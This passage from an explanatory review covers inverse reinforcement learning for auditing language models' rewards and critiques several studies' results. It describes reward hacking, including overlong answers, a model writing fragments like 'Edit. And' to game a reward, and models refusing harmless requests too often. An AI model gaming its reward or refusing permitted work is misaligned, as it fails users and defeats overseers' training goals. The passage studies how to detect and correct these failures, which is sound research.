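In the paper's table, the two methods that sort the texts best recover the rewards furthest from the known one, though the paper's text describes these rewards as the closest. An auditor usually has no known reward to compare with, so would have picked one of these two methods for how well they sort.

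Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter constraints on failures leave a smaller set of rewards that fit. They conclude that this makes the recovered reward more faithful, but the smaller set isn't necessarily centred nearer the true reward. Although the worst reward in the set can't be worse than before, the reward that the method returns can be, as happened here.

Retraining gave a more favourable result. Another model, SmolLM2-360M, produced toxic text about 9% of the time when tuned on an ordinary recovered reward, 6% with a failure-aware one and 4% with the known reward.

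### What happens when a model optimises the recovered reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian IRL on models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, again tuned on a toxicity classifier. For each prompt they took one response from the tuned model, y⁺, and one from the starting model, y⁻. They assumed that the tuned model's response wins the comparison with probability

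$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-k\,[R(y^+) - R(y^-)]\big)}$$

where k is a fixed constant. The reward scores a response without looking at the prompt. This removes the prompt-only ambiguity if the training reward has the same form, as a toxicity classifier's does.

The average recovered reward scored the tuned model's response higher in 75.2% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. Even the true reward can't reach 100%, because the two models being compared often write similar responses. On the first prompt in the politeness example, the true reward would favor the tuned model's reply only 69% of the time, counting ties as half right.

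Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, a measure of its spread, was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, and they present this narrowing as evidence of less ambiguity. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference came from the approximation used to compute the posterior, but if the single round used fewer pairs, the extra data would explain some of the narrowing. The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty.

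A narrow posterior means that few rewards of the assumed form fit the data. Here the assumed form was a weighted sum of the language model's features, but the known reward was a separate neural network that almost certainly doesn't have that form.

In the retraining test, the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". When trained on rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model tuned on the known reward. Pairwise accuracy was little help in predicting this difference, since it was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

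This failure resembles the one for states that an optimal agent never enters. Both models had written mostly ordinary sentences, so the pairs contained little information about how to score gibberish. Reinforcement learning then pushed the model towards text that the pairs didn't cover. Retraining therefore tests a reward on unfamiliar text, which held-out pairs from the same two models can't do.

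### Looking for reward hacking

A model that *hacks* its reward gets a high score from a flawed training reward without doing what the designers intended, as the racing boat did. A good recovered reward should reproduce those flaws, because they helped shape the model.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested this idea with five known reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the starting model. Their method needs only samples of text. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the tuned model with four from the starting model, and trains a network to pick out the tuned one. The network gives response i the probability

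$$P(i \text{ came from the tuned model}) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x,y_j)}$$

With enough data and a flexible enough network, R becomes the log-ratio plus some function of the prompt. That function cancels out of the formula, so training doesn't determine it.

The recovered reward agreed closely with the known one, scoring the same response higher in 84% to 88% of comparisons. The rank correlation between their scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The comparisons are the safer measure if both responses answer the same prompt, because a correlation across prompts also depends on the part of the score that training does not determine.

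Retraining with the recovered reward also came close to reproducing the original tuned model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the retrained model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it preferred each equally often. In a separate comparison, direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the pairs, copied the model better, reaching 49.6% against 48.1% for the recovered reward and 38.5% for simple imitation. The advantage of the recovered reward is that people can inspect it.

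Beigi and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses the reward network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The reward is approximately a sum of contributions from these features. They collected responses they already knew to be hacked and flagged the features that contributed unusually heavily to their scores. For models that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including restating the same point and adding needless caveats. For models that refused too often, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

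The table shows how well three scores separated hacked responses from clean ones. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Type of hacking | Training reward | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
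| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

They then retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features separate needless caution from justified caution. It is weaker evidence about why the models had refused, since a penalty on stock refusals would presumably reduce them whatever their cause.

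The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds of hacking.

### Models whose training reward is unknown

Outsiders don't know the rewards behind most commercial models, so they can judge a recovered reward only by fit or by retraining.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a behavioural model from psychology. In their scenarios, someone has, for example, baked a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The behavioural model is a softmax over a weighted sum of three goals: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good,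 and appearing to have a particular balance between honesty and kindness. From the choices, Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights and the balance the speaker wants to project, on a scale from 0 (kind) to 1 (informative).

Across models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, versions that reasoned briefly before answering projected a balance that was about 0.23 more informative than versions that didn't. More reasoning made no significant further difference. The researchers also tuned two open models, Qwen and Llama, on different preference data and with different algorithms. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the algorithm. The log-ratio could easily fail to show the starting model's influence, because it leaves out whatever that model already had.

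The inferred weights fit held-out answers better than random weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06. But random weights are a weak baseline, and there was no known reward to check the inferred weights against. The inferred weights also shifted sharply when a prompt told the model to be informative or to be kind, more than they do in people given the same instructions. They therefore describe the model together with its instructions, and may not apply under another prompt.

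Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, recovered rewards from responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. They used eight features of a response, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it was. On held-out prompts, the rewards ranked a random GPT-5.1 response above a random one from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

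They were much less useful for choosing among 16 responses by GPT-OSS. A judge model preferred the top-scoring response to a random alternative 54% of the time for adults, which isn't clearly better than chance, and 63% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too alike for the choice to matter much. It's also possible that features that distinguish two models don't help rank one model's responses.

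Retraining went better. Wiliński and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate the demonstrations, a form of behavioural cloning. The judge preferred the clone to the original Qwen 79.0% of the time, and 85.8% of the time after the clone was trained further on the recovered reward. Training the clone on a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings instead lowered the figure to 73.8%, so the recovered reward contained something that the ratings alone did not. But the researchers kept refitting the reward as the model changed, so no single reward accounts for the improvement.

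### New wording and new tasks

Few of these studies tested whether the recovered reward still applies when something changes. The table lists what each one changed after fixing the recovered reward, apart from retraining:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | They added toxic words to sentences or removed them | Scores fell and rose as they should; rewording usually kept the sign of the score but not its size |
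| Patel and colleagues | Comments by people replaced text by models | 82.5% of 10,000 labelled correctly by the failure-aware reward, 77.0% by an ordinary one |
| Bou and colleagues | They put irrelevant keywords into prompts | The posterior was more uncertain about the resulting text |
| Beigi and colleagues | No new task in the main experiments | – |
| Murthy and colleagues | Nothing; the held-out answers covered the same conditions | – |
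| Wiliński and colleagues | Nothing; they fitted new rewards for new data | – |

The variance of the reward that Bou and colleagues recovered is useful as a warning sign. It distinguished between ordinary text and text from altered prompts with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is almost guaranteed, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their averages. High variance therefore shows that a text is unusual, but not whether the reward is wrong about it. Their experiment on helpfulness doesn't test whether the reward transfers, because they fitted a new reward for it.

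None of these experiments tested whether a reward recovered from a tuned model could, unchanged, predict what that model would do on a different kind of task. Such a test would be the equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun. GRACE's test on the simulated Hopper robot involved retraining, but it also kept the task the same.

The most systematic evidence about changed conditions comes from reward models that are trained on preferences, not recovered from a tuned model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model. An *implicit* reward model is the log-ratio, which training adjusts by changing the language model's probabilities. An *explicit* reward model adds a separate output that computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the text.

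In a small experiment, explicit and implicit models both learned to prefer responses that agree with a statement to responses that disagree, and both were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time.

A language model's next-word probabilities add up to 1, so training that makes "Yes" more likely takes probability from other words that could appear in the same place, including "Sure". The log-ratio for "Sure" can then fall even though "Sure" means the same thing as "Yes". An explicit model can raise both scores together because the two words have similar internal representations.

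The log-ratio accurately measures how tuning changed the model's wording, and the model has become less likely to say "Sure". But an auditor who read the log-ratio as a preference about meaning would wrongly conclude that the model dislikes agreeing. A separate reward network, like the one Beigi and colleagues train, may avoid this mistake by treating similar texts alike, though it and the audited model may not treat the same texts as similar.

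Swamy and colleagues had explained the weakness of implicit reward models differently, by arguing that judging a text is simpler than writing one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. They trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It was right 99.3% of the time on new networks, yet it couldn't produce any correct routes. The difference in difficulty between judging and writing may still help explain why training on an explicit reward gives better language models, but it doesn't explain why implicit models rank responses less accurately.

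Larger experiments used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly after training on preferences about general chat:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on the new subjects, and Razin and colleagues have not settled why. When the researchers trained the models on maths instead, both kinds ranked about 97% of new maths answers correctly. On a different set of maths problems, the explicit models were right 98.8% of the time and the implicit ones 51.5%. On chat and code, neither did noticeably better than chance.
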